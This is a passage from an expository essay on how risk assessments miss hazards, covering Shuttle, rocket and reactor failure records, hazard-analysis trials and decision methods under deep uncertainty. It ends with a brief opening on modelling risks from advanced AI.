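NASA lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been under 1%, so the record is strong evidence against even the most pessimistic end of the 1982 range. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between the other estimates. A constant risk of 1 in 35 would have given a 26% chance of two losses or fewer, and a constant risk of 1 in 131 would have given a 28% chance of two or more. The figures from 2003 onward look close to the record, but the analysts who produced them already knew about both accidents.

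The 1983 estimate was much better than the 1982 one, and it came before either accident. But nobody could have told from the Shuttle's own flights which to believe. Even at a risk of 1 in 35 per flight, there was an even chance that all 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last would succeed.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated how much risk a good analysis would have missed, starting from *Shuttle Risk Progression*, in which NASA analysts applied the latest Shuttle PRA to the vehicle as it had been at each earlier launch. In hindsight, the crew of the first flight had about a 1 in 12 chance of dying. To recalculate the risk as if neither accident had happened, Benjamin and colleagues lowered the probabilities of debris strikes during ascent and of catastrophic failure in the solid rocket motors to the values that analysts gave them at the end of the programme. Just before the 25th flight, on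 which *Challenger* was lost, the risk with hindsight was about five times the risk without it, so *m* was about 4. Before the 87th flight, *m* was about 2.

Nobody did a full-scope PRA in 1986, so the lower figure is a guess about what competent analysts would have concluded. It assumes they would have rated the two dangers about as low as later analysts did after NASA had worked on them, but some engineers at the time were more worried than that. The loss of *Challenger* doesn't confirm the factor of five. If the true risk had been 1 in 60 per flight, a fifth of 1 in 12, the chance of losing a crew within 25 flights would still have been about one in three.

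The ratio also changed as NASA changed the vehicle. The redesign after *Challenger* cut the total risk by about 40%, the new way of applying foam raised it by about 80%, and the changes after *Columbia* cut it by about 35%. A sequel with the same main title, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), describes the risk as moving in steps rather than along the smooth curve engineers usually expect as a system matures. It adds that risk can rise when managers trade safety margin for performance.

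### Early failures of other rockets

Other rockets failed often enough for analysts to rely more on failure counts. Benjamin and colleagues studied 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among those with at least five launches, 21 of the first 75 launches failed, or 28%, compared with about 7% of all launches across the 19 systems.

They then tried to separate known from omitted risk for three rocket families. Most of these programmes had never had a PRA, so they estimated the split from how quickly failures became rarer. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War, they put the initial total risk at about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. For Delta, the total and known risks were roughly equal, because engineers had already found and fixed most of the hidden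 weaknesses in Thor, the older rocket it was based on. Thor had failed in five of the ten launches in its first year.

In all three families and the Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues found that the early risk fell at about the same rate:

risk at flight *n* = initial risk × e^(−0.018*n*)

The risk halves about every 40 flights. For Molniya and Soyuz, the fitted curve starts at 72% and falls to 35% after 40 flights and 17% after 80. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the shared rate to a shared policy of removing each unexpected cause of failure as soon as it appeared.

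However, omitted risks do not cause all early failures. A rocket may fail because its builders controlled a recognised danger badly, and later rockets may be better made. Benjamin and colleagues allow for this in their analysis of other equipment. Hydromechanical devices, for example, were up to 12 times as likely to fail at first as when mature. The paper attributes a factor of 2 to better technology, similar to the fall in known risk it found for the Shuttle, and the remaining factor of 6 to omitted risks. The estimate of 6 depends on how much of the improvement is attributed to better technology.

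The engineer also can't expect her plant to improve as fast as Atlas did. Atlas failed on ten of its first 19 flights, and each failure gave engineers something to fix. Operators of a plant that releases poison once in 10,000 years get almost no such lessons, so they have to learn from minor incidents, which may have different causes.

### Core melts, predicted and observed

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years at US plants. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island in the United States, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues add that the first two accidents happened within about the first 4,000 reactor-years, which gives a rate ten times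 the prediction. They conclude that the true risk in 1975 was four to ten times the study's figure. The upper end is less convincing, because a count that stops soon after an accident tends to give a high rate.

If the prediction had been right for every reactor in the world, the expected number of accidents by 2012 would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. That is fairly strong evidence that the prediction was too low, but three accidents are too few to show by how much. A standard 95% interval for the ratio of the true rate to the predicted one runs from about 0.8 to 12. The prediction was also for American plants, and the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that the study did not cover.

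Analysts disagree about how to count Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues treat it as one accident because it had one initiating event, although by the usual account three reactor cores melted there. Counting each core separately gives five melts in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one in 3,000, which is six to seven times the predicted rate. This seems the better comparison, since the prediction and the years of operation are both counted per reactor. But the three melts had a common cause, so they provide less evidence than three separate accidents would.

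Researchers also disagree about which accidents came from omitted risks. According to Benjamin and colleagues, only Fukushima came from a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate instruments for diagnosing the problem, a flaw the Reactor Safety Study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover. If only Fukushima counts, the accident rate is about one in 15,000, which is close to the prediction, and the study was roughly right about the risks it included.

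A defender of the study could argue that it did cover Three Mile Island. During the accident, coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The study had named small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had pointed this out the year before the accident. Whether the study's list included the accident depends on how broadly one reads its entries for small leaks and human error.

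Fukushima could also count as an omission. A thesis on the accident, *Evaluation of Epistemic Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, finds that the plant's PRA did not include an earthquake and tsunami that together flooded the site and cut off all power. The analysts had underestimated how high a tsunami could be and assumed a negligible chance of several emergency diesel generators failing at once. The flood disabled 12 of the 13. On this view, none of the three accidents came from a risk that analysts had both listed and estimated well.

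The thesis nevertheless warns against drawing strong conclusions from one accident, because Fukushima may have been within the range of uncertainty the PRA had given. This is a reasonable defence of the PRA as an honest estimate, but a range that wide makes it less useful for checking whether the risk is below a limit. Lewis and colleagues had objected that the Reactor Safety Study's stated margin of error was too narrow. A wider margin would have been easier to reconcile with later accidents, but would also have given regulators less reason to think that the plants were safe enough.

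### How many hazards a search finds

An estimate of total risk can be too low because it omits a hazard or because it gives a hazard the wrong probability, and accident records don't separate these errors. Researchers can study the omissions separately by applying several hazard analysis methods to one plant and seeing what each misses. J. R. Taylor of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory did this in the early 1980s. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (1981), Taylor said that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

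*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes a trial on a small plant that separated methanol from another chemical. It defines completeness both as the share of hazards that an analysis finds and as the share of the expected loss that those hazards account for. An analysis could do well on one measure and badly on the other, because a single missed hazard can contribute more expected loss than all the others combined.

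The team began with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They went through the plant one vessel at a time, asking what could make the temperature, pressure or level depart from normal and what would happen if it did. This led to 12 design changes. They then went through the operating instructions, asking what would happen if an operator did each step too early, too late, not at all or to the wrong piece of equipment, which led to 23 more changes. The HAZOP had missed many of these problems because the team did it before the instructions were available and because what counts as normal in such a plant changes from one step to the next. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes checking the design against a list of failures drawn from some 2,000 accident reports and found one more hazard.

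The HAZOP and the review of operator errors together found 99% of the roughly 200 significant hazards that could be identified from the diagrams. Testing the completed plant revealed about 20 others. Taylor and colleagues therefore estimated that desk methods had found about 90% of the hazards.

That figure is probably too high, because it assumes no hazards remained to be found. The plant had only just started up, and the team had left out repair and maintenance. The figure also gives every hazard equal weight. If the missing 10% were no worse than average, *m* would be only about 0.1, but the Shuttle's *m* of 4 came mainly from two underestimated dangers.

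The most serious oversight at the Danish plant was of the same kind. A single fault in the control system could have opened the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel and released boiling methanol. The team had noticed the problem months earlier, but their note about it was ambiguous and they had made some partial fixes, so they did not return to it until the last days of testing. Taylor and colleagues concluded that analysts should re-examine a plant after finding a solution to a safety problem.

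The trial also showed how much the search method can matter. The team had already done a HAZOP on a chemical reactor design that shared some types of equipment with the distillation unit. For those types, the reactor study recorded 9 possible disturbances and the distillation study recorded 19. In the distillation study, the team used forms that listed common causes of trouble. Taylor and colleagues thought the forms helped, especially near the end of long meetings when people were tired, but the team had also gained experience from the reactor study.

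Later work suggests that HAZOP can miss many hazardous scenarios. *A New Semi-Automated HAZID Method for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios* (Park, Bansod and colleagues, 2017) reports that in case studies, a method that follows the flow of material through a plant found more than twice as many scenarios as HAZOP. If the extra scenarios were real and distinct, HAZOP had found fewer than half. But the number of scenarios depends on how finely analysts divide them, so twice as many scenarios need not mean twice as much risk.

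Park and colleagues also describe a review of 46 accident investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board. In 21 cases, the accident was directly related to problems with hazard analysis. Nobody had done an analysis in nine of these. In eight, the analysts had not learned from earlier incidents, and in four they had not identified a credible scenario for the accident. This suggests that many omissions are avoidable, since in 17 of the 21 cases the company had either done no analysis or overlooked past experience. The figures can't show how often hazard analysis fails, because the Board doesn't investigate accidents that a good analysis prevented.

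Some omissions come from how analysts simplify the list of hazards. *Reducing unknown risk* (Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues, 2020) points out that companies often use the worst case to represent a group of similar scenarios, which can hide smaller, more likely accidents. The paper concludes that hazard identification can never be finished, partly because plants and technologies keep changing.

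### A margin for omitted risk

NASA's safety advisory panel warned in its 2014 report that the actual risk of the agency's new rocket and crew capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, and called for a healthy margin between the calculated risk and the limit. The ratio *m* gives a simple way to set one. If the known risk is *K*, the omitted risk is *mK*, and the total is *K* + *mK*, or *K*(1 + *m*). The total stays below a limit *L* only if

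*K* < *L* / (1 + *m*)

Benjamin and colleagues suggest values of *m* for systems not yet in operation, and a value of zero for those with a long record. The last column of the table shows the rule applied to the imaginary plant's limit of 10 in 100,000 a year.

| *m* | Conditions | Main basis | Known risk must be below (in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | Four rocket systems after 125 flights | 10 |
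| About 1 | Little time pressure, familiar technology, safety ahead of cost and schedule | Delta, first 75 flights | 5 |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least as important as safety | Atlas, first 75 flights | 3.3 |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ahead of cost and schedule | Shuttle, if the changes after *Columbia* had been in place from the start | 3.3 |
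| About 4 | Significant time pressure and new technology, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Shuttle, first 75 flights | 2 |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, technology far beyond past experience, safety well behind cost or schedule | Molniya and Soyuz, first 75 flights | 1 |

With a known risk of 4 in 100,000, the plant passes only under the conditions in the top two rows. If its owners built it in a hurry with new technology and gave cost the same priority as safety, the estimated total would be 20 in 100,000, twice the limit. An *m* of 4 means the analysis captured a fifth of the risk. Everett and Dezfuli's completeness factor of 0.3 corresponds to an *m* of about 2.3, and the plant would fail at that value too.

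Benjamin and colleagues offer these numbers as guidelines, and the evidence doesn't support a stricter use. Most rows rest mainly on one rocket programme, and time pressure, new technology and management priorities tended to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. The table also gives an *m* of about 1 for conditions like Delta's. That extra allowance may be sensible, but it isn't based on Delta's record, in which the study found almost no omitted risk.

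The top row is especially hard to apply outside rocketry. When a system fails several times in a hundred launches, 125 launches give engineers a fair idea of whether its risk has levelled off. For a plant, 125 years without a release would still leave a 95% upper bound of 2.4% a year, which is 240 times the limit. The guidelines are also meant for a full-scope PRA whose estimate of the known risk agrees with experience from similar systems, so the ratios don't apply if the analysts deliberately left out fires or floods.

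The rule can mislead people trying to make a system safer. Benjamin and colleagues express omitted risk as a multiple of known risk because measures taken against one danger often protect against others. After *Columbia*, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, which also helped it find damage from meteoroids and space debris. But some improvements reduce only the known risk. Suppose the plant's *m* is 4, with a known risk of 4 in 100,000 and an omitted risk of 16, and a better backup pump cuts the known risk to 2. If the engineer keeps *m* at 4, she will calculate that the total has fallen from 20 to 10. But the pump does nothing about the omitted hazards, so the total is really 18 and *m* has risen to 8. An operator who wanted to pass the test cheaply could fix only the dangers on the list.

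### Ranking dangers without trusting the total

The margin rule takes the known risk as given, but that figure may be unreliable too. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) reviewed the evidence on quantitative risk assessment, which includes PRA, and rejected the claim that its totals are accurate enough to compare with a limit. In one example, an aircraft system must have a dangerous fault less than once in a million flight hours, and the analysis gives 0.8 in a million. That result shows the system meets the requirement only if the error is below 0.2 in a million, which by the margin rule means an *m* below 0.25.

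Rae and colleagues' main evidence comes from exercises in which several teams assessed the same industrial plants, using the same source data but methods of their own choice. Their estimates for the same outcome, such as civilian deaths from a gas release, often differed by a factor of more than 1,000 and sometimes by as much as a million. When two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 30. Rae and colleagues found no studies that contradicted these results.

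This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a single team's total, but the size of the error probably varies widely across industries. The Reactor Safety Study's prediction was within a factor of about 12 of the true worldwide rate, if the 95% interval is right. A method that always erred by a factor of 1,000 would be very unlikely to come that close.

Defenders of PRA often value it for reasons other than its estimate of total risk. Rae and colleagues describe a 2004 defence by the risk analyst George Apostolakis, who chose not to defend such estimates. He argued that people need to put numbers on scenarios to decide which deserve attention first, and that doing so helps people from different disciplines combine their knowledge and see where they need more research. NASA used the Shuttle's PRA partly in this way. According to *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, managers first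 used it to evaluate possible upgrades, such as an electric power unit, and later to support decisions about whether to fly.

Rae and colleagues find these benefits plausible and think a well-done assessment probably does help people design safer systems. They object that nobody has tested whether it helps more than cheaper methods without numbers. People who do these assessments believe the numbers are useful, but they have had no comparison group. Rae and colleagues propose that reviewers check assessments against a list of common flaws, such as leaving out natural disasters, human actions, software, organisational failures, or operations like start-up and maintenance. A reviewer with that list might have questioned the treatment of tsunamis at Fukushima or of operators in the reactor studies of the 1970s.

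Some errors affect a ranking of risks less than they affect the total. If every probability at the plant is ten times too low, the total is wrong but the pump chain is still the largest listed risk. Omissions do more damage to a ranking. In Benjamin and colleagues' reconstruction, most of the Shuttle's total risk before the 25th flight came from dangers that the two accidents later revealed. A PRA at that time would have ranked those dangers far too low, and managers who followed it would have spent their money on smaller ones.

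The engineer has a similar problem. The hazards on her list add up to a risk of 4 in 100,000, and the pump chain ranks first at 2.5. If the cleaning fluid in the storage tank, which isn't on the list, adds another 20 in 100,000, even a perfect backup pump would remove only about a tenth of the total risk. The pump may still be worth its price, but she can conclude from the ranking only that the pumps are the most dangerous weakness she listed.

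## Making decisions without one agreed probability

The engineer's calculation may have left out most of the risk, and she can't tell how much. Suppose the plant's owners, its insurer and the nearby town each have a different figure for *u*, and none of them can persuade the others. They still have to decide what to build. In several methods for handling such deep uncertainty, analysts start with the decision rather than with probabilities, as they usually would. They look for the conditions in which a plan would fail, then ask how likely those conditions are.

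### Testing a plan against many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed one of these methods, robust decision making, at the American research organisation RAND. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present it as an alternative to analysis based on a single best-estimate future. The work goes in a loop:

1. The people involved set out their goals, the plans open to them, the factors they are unsure about, and a computer model that connects these.
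2. Analysts run each plan through the model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of the uncertain factors each time.
3. They search the results for a few simple conditions that separate the futures in which a plan meets its goals from those in which it fails.
4. Everyone considers whether those conditions are likely enough to matter, and what avoiding them would cost.
5. They revise the plan and run it again.

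A robust plan does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is the best plan in few of them. People who disagree about which future is likely may still accept the same plan.

Robalino and Lempert used an early version of the method to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for low-carbon technology, both together, and neither. They ran a model with 30 uncertain inputs in 1,611 futures. Every future matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Taxes alone worked best if climate damage was small or new technology spread easily. Otherwise the combination worked best, and it did only slightly worse than taxes alone in the futures that favored taxes. They then used a computer to search for futures that would overturn this conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing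 the paper and found none.

### Whether to raise a terminal in Los Angeles

The Port of Los Angeles has twenty container terminals, with high-voltage cables under them about 2.8 metres above mean sea level. Raising a terminal costs much less during a major upgrade than at other times, so the port had to consider whether to do so at the next upgrade. In *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) studied this choice, building on Lempert (2012). They assumed that protecting a terminal would add 1% to the cost of the upgrade. Without that protection, frequent flooding could force the port to write off and rebuild a terminal that still had years of use left.

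Sriver and colleagues gave the well-understood part of sea-level rise an ordinary probability distribution. They gave five other factors only a range: how fast the sea might rise if land ice began to melt abruptly, when that would start, how variable hourly sea levels would become, how long the terminal would last, and how much flooding the port would tolerate. Protection paid for itself in 173 of the 500 combinations they ran of these five factors. In a few cases it saved up to 20 times its cost.

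Most of the cases where protection was worth its cost met three conditions: abrupt sea-level rise started soon and was fast, the terminal lasted more than 50 years, and the spread of hourly sea levels grew by at least 3%. Protection was worth its cost in 109 of the 113 combinations that met all three conditions, but also in another 64 that did not.

The next step was to work out how likely this scenario would have to be to justify the expense. The break-even probability *P* is the value at which the expected saving is zero:

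*P* × (average saving in the scenario) + (1 − *P*) × (average saving in all other cases) = 0

Protecting the terminal would break even if the scenario had about a 7% chance of occurring, which implies that the average gain in the scenario was about 13 times the average loss outside it. Sriver and colleagues compared this figure with two sets of sea-level projections, which gave a 14% and a 16% chance of the abrupt rise. For the whole scenario to reach 7%, the chance of a long-lived terminal multiplied by the chance of more variable seas had to be at least 44–50%. If those two chances were equal, each would have to be about two in three. The port had never kept a terminal for 50 years without a major overhaul, and the required change in hourly sea levels was at the high end of the evidence. Sriver and colleagues concluded that the port could reasonably leave this terminal as it was, although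 protection might have been worthwhile at one of four facilities they examined.

A break-even probability is useful when estimates keep changing. Sriver and colleagues note that adding new mechanisms to ice-sheet models can radically change the projections. If scientists discovered such a mechanism, the 14–16% estimate might double, but the 7% break-even probability would stay the same because it comes from the port's costs and the cases in the model. The port could then check whether the new estimate was high enough to change its decision. If it gave each of the other two conditions a 50% chance, for example, the chance of abrupt sea-level rise would have to reach 28%.

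Sriver and colleagues also did a full probabilistic analysis, with a distribution for nearly every factor, and it led to the same advice. Even for a terminal that lasted 100 years, the chance that protection would pay for itself was at most 16%. In this case, robust decision making had the advantage of showing how much the decision depended on weak evidence about ice and storms, but it required more judgments from the analysts and the port.

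### Planning to change course

The port had to choose at a fixed date, but some decisions can wait. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands developed adaptive pathways for choices that can be made in stages. Planners first set a target, such as keeping a town dry, then find each possible measure's tipping point, the conditions in which it would no longer meet the target. They draw the possible sequences like a metro map, where each line is a measure and the stations are points for changing to another. The finished plan includes a first step, any work needed to keep later options open, and the signals planners will use to decide when to switch.

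Dutch planners wanted to know how much climate change a measure could withstand because new national climate scenarios in 2006 had forced them to update plans based on the earlier scenarios. A statement such as "This dike is high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre" stays true when the forecast changes, although the date when that is expected to happen may change.

The signal has to come early enough to act on. Suppose the dike can cope with 50 cm of sea-level rise, a replacement takes 20 years to build, and the sea is rising by 1 cm a year. The town must start building when the rise reaches 30 cm. If the rate then triples, the sea will pass 50 cm after about seven years, 13 years before the new dike is finished. The town could start at 10 cm instead, but it might pay for a dike decades before needing it. Haasnoot and colleagues also found that floods can make poor signals because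 extreme events are too rare to reveal a trend in time. A steadier measurement, even one unrelated to the official target, may work better.

*Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space* (Maven's Notebook, 2024) quotes Haasnoot as saying that the approach is "not like the silver bullet for everything" and suits cases with large uncertainty and long-term effects. It suits the engineer's plant less well because a storage tank can burst without years of warning. People also have to choose what to monitor, and they usually choose dangers they already know about.

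### Choosing by the worst case

Decision theorists have also proposed rules that compare plans without using any probabilities. Let *V*(*a*, *s*) be the value of plan *a* if the world turns out to be in state *s*. The maximin rule, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the plan with the best worst case:

choose *a* to maximise [ the minimum over *s* of *V*(*a*, *s*) ]

Savage proposed minimax regret. The regret of a plan in a given state is how much worse it does there than the best available plan would have done. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

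choose *a* to minimise [ the maximum over *s* of (best *V* in *s* − *V*(*a*, *s*)) ]

The table shows the yearly profit, in millions of dollars, from three plans for the engineer's plant. A large release costs $10 billion. At first her list contains only the first two columns, and the other two are hazards she might discover later.

| Plan | No accident | Pumps fail | New: tank bursts | New: icy road |
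|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100 | −9,900 | −9,900 | 100 |
| Add a third pump | 90 | 40 | −9,910 | 90 |
| Keep less poison on site | 60 | 50 | 50 | −200 |

With only the first two columns, the worst cases are −9,900 for changing nothing, 40 for buying the third pump and 50 for keeping less poison on site, so by maximin she should keep less poison. The largest regrets are 9,950, 10 and 40 respectively, so by minimax regret she should buy the pump.

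She then learns that the tank could burst. A third pump would do nothing to prevent that, and its largest regret jumps from 10 to 9,960, the worst of the three. Suppose she had instead discovered a problem with keeping less poison on site. The plant would need daily deliveries, and a lorry could crash on an icy road, whereas less frequent deliveries could wait for a thaw. Her choices would then be different again:

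| Hazards on the list | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps | Less poison | Third pump |
| Pumps and tank | Less poison | Less poison |
| Pumps and icy road | Third pump | Third pump |
| Pumps, tank and icy road | Less poison | Less poison |

Neither rule uses a probability, but both depend on the list of hazards. They can be more sensitive to it than an expected-value calculation, because one new hazard can determine the decision however unlikely it is. Adding a hazard with a 1 in a billion chance to an expected-value calculation could leave the result almost unchanged.

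### How far from the estimate

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from an estimate and measures how wrong it could be before a plan stops being good enough. If *s*₀ is the estimate, *r* is the lowest acceptable result, and *U*(*α*, *s*₀) is the set of values within a distance *α* of the estimate, then

robustness of *a* = the largest *α* for which *V*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *r* at every *s* in *U*(*α*, *s*₀)

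The rule is to choose the plan with the greatest robustness. For the plant as a whole, suppose the engineer estimates *u* at 1 in 100,000. The plant meets its limit as long as *u* stays below 6 in 100,000, so she can be wrong by up to 5 in 100,000. If her estimate were 5 in 100,000, she could be wrong by only 1 in 100,000.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap decision theory since 2006. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, he argues that its robustness model is a simple case of maximin and is inherently local, because it measures outward from the estimate. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) adds that vast regions of possible values may have no effect on the result.

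Suppose the engineer is choosing between two pump seals and doesn't know how fast the pump will vibrate. The first seal holds between 10 and 30 hertz. The second holds from 0 to 100 hertz, except between 28 and 29, where it resonates and tears. If her estimate is 20 hertz, the first seal has a robustness of 10 and the second a robustness of 8, so she should choose the first. The calculation doesn't take into account that the first seal fails everywhere above 30. If her estimate is 50, the first seal fails at the estimate itself and the second has a robustness of 21. Her choice therefore depends on the estimate, even when it is little better than a guess.

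Info-gap has one advantage over ordinary maximin. Maximin requires somebody to decide which states are possible, whereas an info-gap analyst doesn't need to set a limit on how wrong the estimate could be. Info-gap works best when the estimate is good and the main worry is a small error. Sniedovich notes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that scholars in many fields have applied the same model to small disturbances for at least fifty years, under the name "radius of stability". But an unlisted hazard is often not an error in any estimate. For example, no value for the pump's vibration represents a bursting tank. Sniedovich objects in *Risk Analysis 101* (2012) to a published proposal to use info-gap for unknown unknowns, and he seems right on this point.

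### When maximin is worth its price

With the tank on the list, the engineer should keep less poison on site under both worst-case rules, which costs $40 million a year in lost profit. Compared with changing nothing, keeping less is worth that cost on average only if the yearly chance of a large release is above 0.4%, or 40 times the plant's limit. She may not know *u*, but she probably knows that the total chance isn't that high. In the earlier betting example, her range for the total went no higher than 0.024%.

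In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because following it is likely to make people worse off. He lists four conditions under which it is attractive, but in two of them the worst case is so bad or so likely that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would already justify eliminating it. Maximin has a distinct role mainly when nobody can assign probabilities at all.

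*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Rawls's defence of maximin. Rawls thought the rule made sense when people have no reliable probabilities, care very little about gains above what the cautious choice guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied this to environmental policy. In his example, one option pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, most people would choose the second option and give up the chance of an extra $50.

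Economists have objected that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk, since a person who follows it will give up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of the worst outcome. Sunstein replies that "the slightest chance" is a probability, so the objection fails when there is no probability to assign. But he accepts that the objection can succeed when uncertainty has bounds. If regulators know that the chance of a disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, they can't reasonably act as if they knew nothing. The engineer is in that position. She could instead apply maximin to her range of probabilities and judge each plan by its expected value at the worst point in the range, as Ellsberg's cautious player in effect did.

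Maximin becomes more expensive with each hazard added to the list. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities, and as many others that are extremely bad and have known probabilities of up to 90%. Eliminating any one of them is expensive. If the society spends all its money on the potential catastrophes, it will have none left to prevent a very bad event that will almost certainly happen.

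Sunstein would therefore have regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions without probabilities. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a loss of $10 million at worst. Under maximin they should ban it, although the possible loss is small and the possible gain is two hundred times as large. When the possible losses and gains are both enormous, he thinks decision theory can't supply a simple rule. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting would be imprudent, even if people end up taking too many precautions. Such excess becomes harder to accept as the number of hazards grows.

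### The futures are also a list

Critics can object that people who choose a set of futures are choosing probabilities without admitting it. Choosing the plan that succeeds in the most futures amounts to treating every simulated future as equally likely. Suppose a plan succeeds in 80 of 100 simulated futures. If the analysts add 100 more versions of the futures in which it fails, it succeeds in only 80 of 200, although nobody has learned anything about the world.

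The Port of Los Angeles study avoided part of this problem. Sriver and colleagues state that their 500 cases do not show how likely each one is. Reading the 173 favourable cases as a 35% chance would have been far off the full probabilistic analysis, in which the chance never exceeded 16%. But they weighted the cases equally when they calculated the 7% break-even figure. They point out that if the cases with the largest savings are less likely than the rest, the figure should be higher, which would strengthen the argument against protecting the terminal. Because they state this assumption openly, others can change it and recalculate the figure, which makes it less troubling than a hidden one.

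Leaving a possible future out of the analysis is also a judgment about its probability. Gardiner would apply maximin only to realistic threats, since otherwise people could block any plan by inventing a disaster. Sunstein observes that someone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic must already think it very unlikely. The engineer makes this judgment when deciding whether to include a column for the icy road in the table.

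Simulation can't add a hazard that the model can't represent. Robalino and Lempert used a computer to search for awkward combinations of their 30 inputs, but the search would not have found a 31st input that they had forgotten. In the port study, a terminal could fail early only through flooding, so none of the 500 futures included an earthquake that damaged the wharf. More runs would have covered the same possibilities in finer detail.

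Robust decision making has some advantage over conventional risk assessment because its analysts deliberately look for failures and can include the futures that different groups fear. They are therefore less likely to drop a known hazard just because one team considered it negligible. This helps with underappreciated risks, such as those that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, but much less with hazards that none of the participants has thought of.

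### Precautions that work whatever the cause

It makes sense to guard against unlisted hazards with measures that work whatever the cause. Suppose a siren and an evacuation plan would halve the deaths from any release, while a perfect backup pump would only remove 2.5 in 100,000 from the yearly risk. The siren would halve the harm from the listed 4 and from *u*, which is worth as much as removing (4 + *u*)/2. If the two cost the same and releases are equally deadly, the siren saves more lives whenever *u* is above 1 in 100,000. The engineer needs only a rough idea of her catch-all to choose between them. However, the siren wouldn't make a release less likely, so an operator who cared only about meeting a limit on that probability would buy the pump.

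Redundancy protects against more causes of failure if the backups fail for different reasons. A third pump of the same make in the same basement would fail in the same flood as the others. A gravity-fed cooling tank on a hill would keep working through the flood, a power cut or a faulty batch of pumps, even if nobody had found the fault yet. It would not help if a tank of poison burst. Keeping less poison on site protects against more causes of a release than any cooling system can, but it requires more deliveries, which bring their own danger.

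Slower exposure gives people time to discover a hazard while it can harm only a few. Suppose a company wants to build 100 plants of a new design with a hidden fault that causes a release once in ten plant-years. Opening them all at once would lead to about ten releases in the first year. If the company ran ten plants for five years and agreed to stop at the first release, it would have a 99.5% chance of finding the fault before building the rest. But if the fault caused a release once in 10,000 plant-years, the same trial would have only a 0.5% chance of revealing it. A small trial also can't reveal harm that appears only at scale or after decades, as the damage from the refrigerants did.

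Such a discovery is more useful when the decision can be reversed. The company can close a plant within days of finding a fault, whereas the makers of the refrigerants could stop production but couldn't recover gas already in the atmosphere. If two designs look equally safe, this is a reason to prefer the one that is easier to abandon.

Sunstein notes that delaying a regulation can also lead to many deaths, as in a pandemic, and that regulators who want to wait because they lack information may be unable to calculate the harm of waiting for the same reason. A slower rollout of a safer plant would keep older, more dangerous plants open longer. The case for delay is strongest when people expect to learn from it and the old arrangement is tolerable in the meantime.

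### Whether the decisions turn out better

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says robust decision making aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. There is little evidence yet on whether people who use it get better results. Researchers have tested some of its tools and displays in laboratory and field experiments, but its developers say it needs much more evaluation. Users of adaptive pathways have also called for planners to share their experience, and for more attention to who will govern and pay for plans that last for decades.

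Supporters mostly describe successes in which people reached agreement. In the Colorado River basin, parties with competing interests used robust decision making to agree on which future conditions threatened their water supply. That is valuable, but people can agree on a bad plan. It may take fifty years to learn whether a port was right not to raise a terminal, and even a flood wouldn't prove the decision wrong, since a good decision can turn out badly. Rae and colleagues complained that people who assess risks with numbers had no comparison group, and most people who plan without an agreed probability don't have one either.

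## Finding and quantifying hazards from advanced AI

A plant engineer can look for hazards using a diagram of pipes, pumps and tanks. Companies that develop advanced AI have no comparable diagram, because a single model may write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out tasks on the internet, and a more capable model soon replaces it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the resulting risks, argues that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but that nobody can yet do this for the most advanced AI. The record of reactors and rockets suggests that engineers in those industries do this less well than the paper claims, but the difference between them and AI developers is still large.

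### Why the list keeps growing

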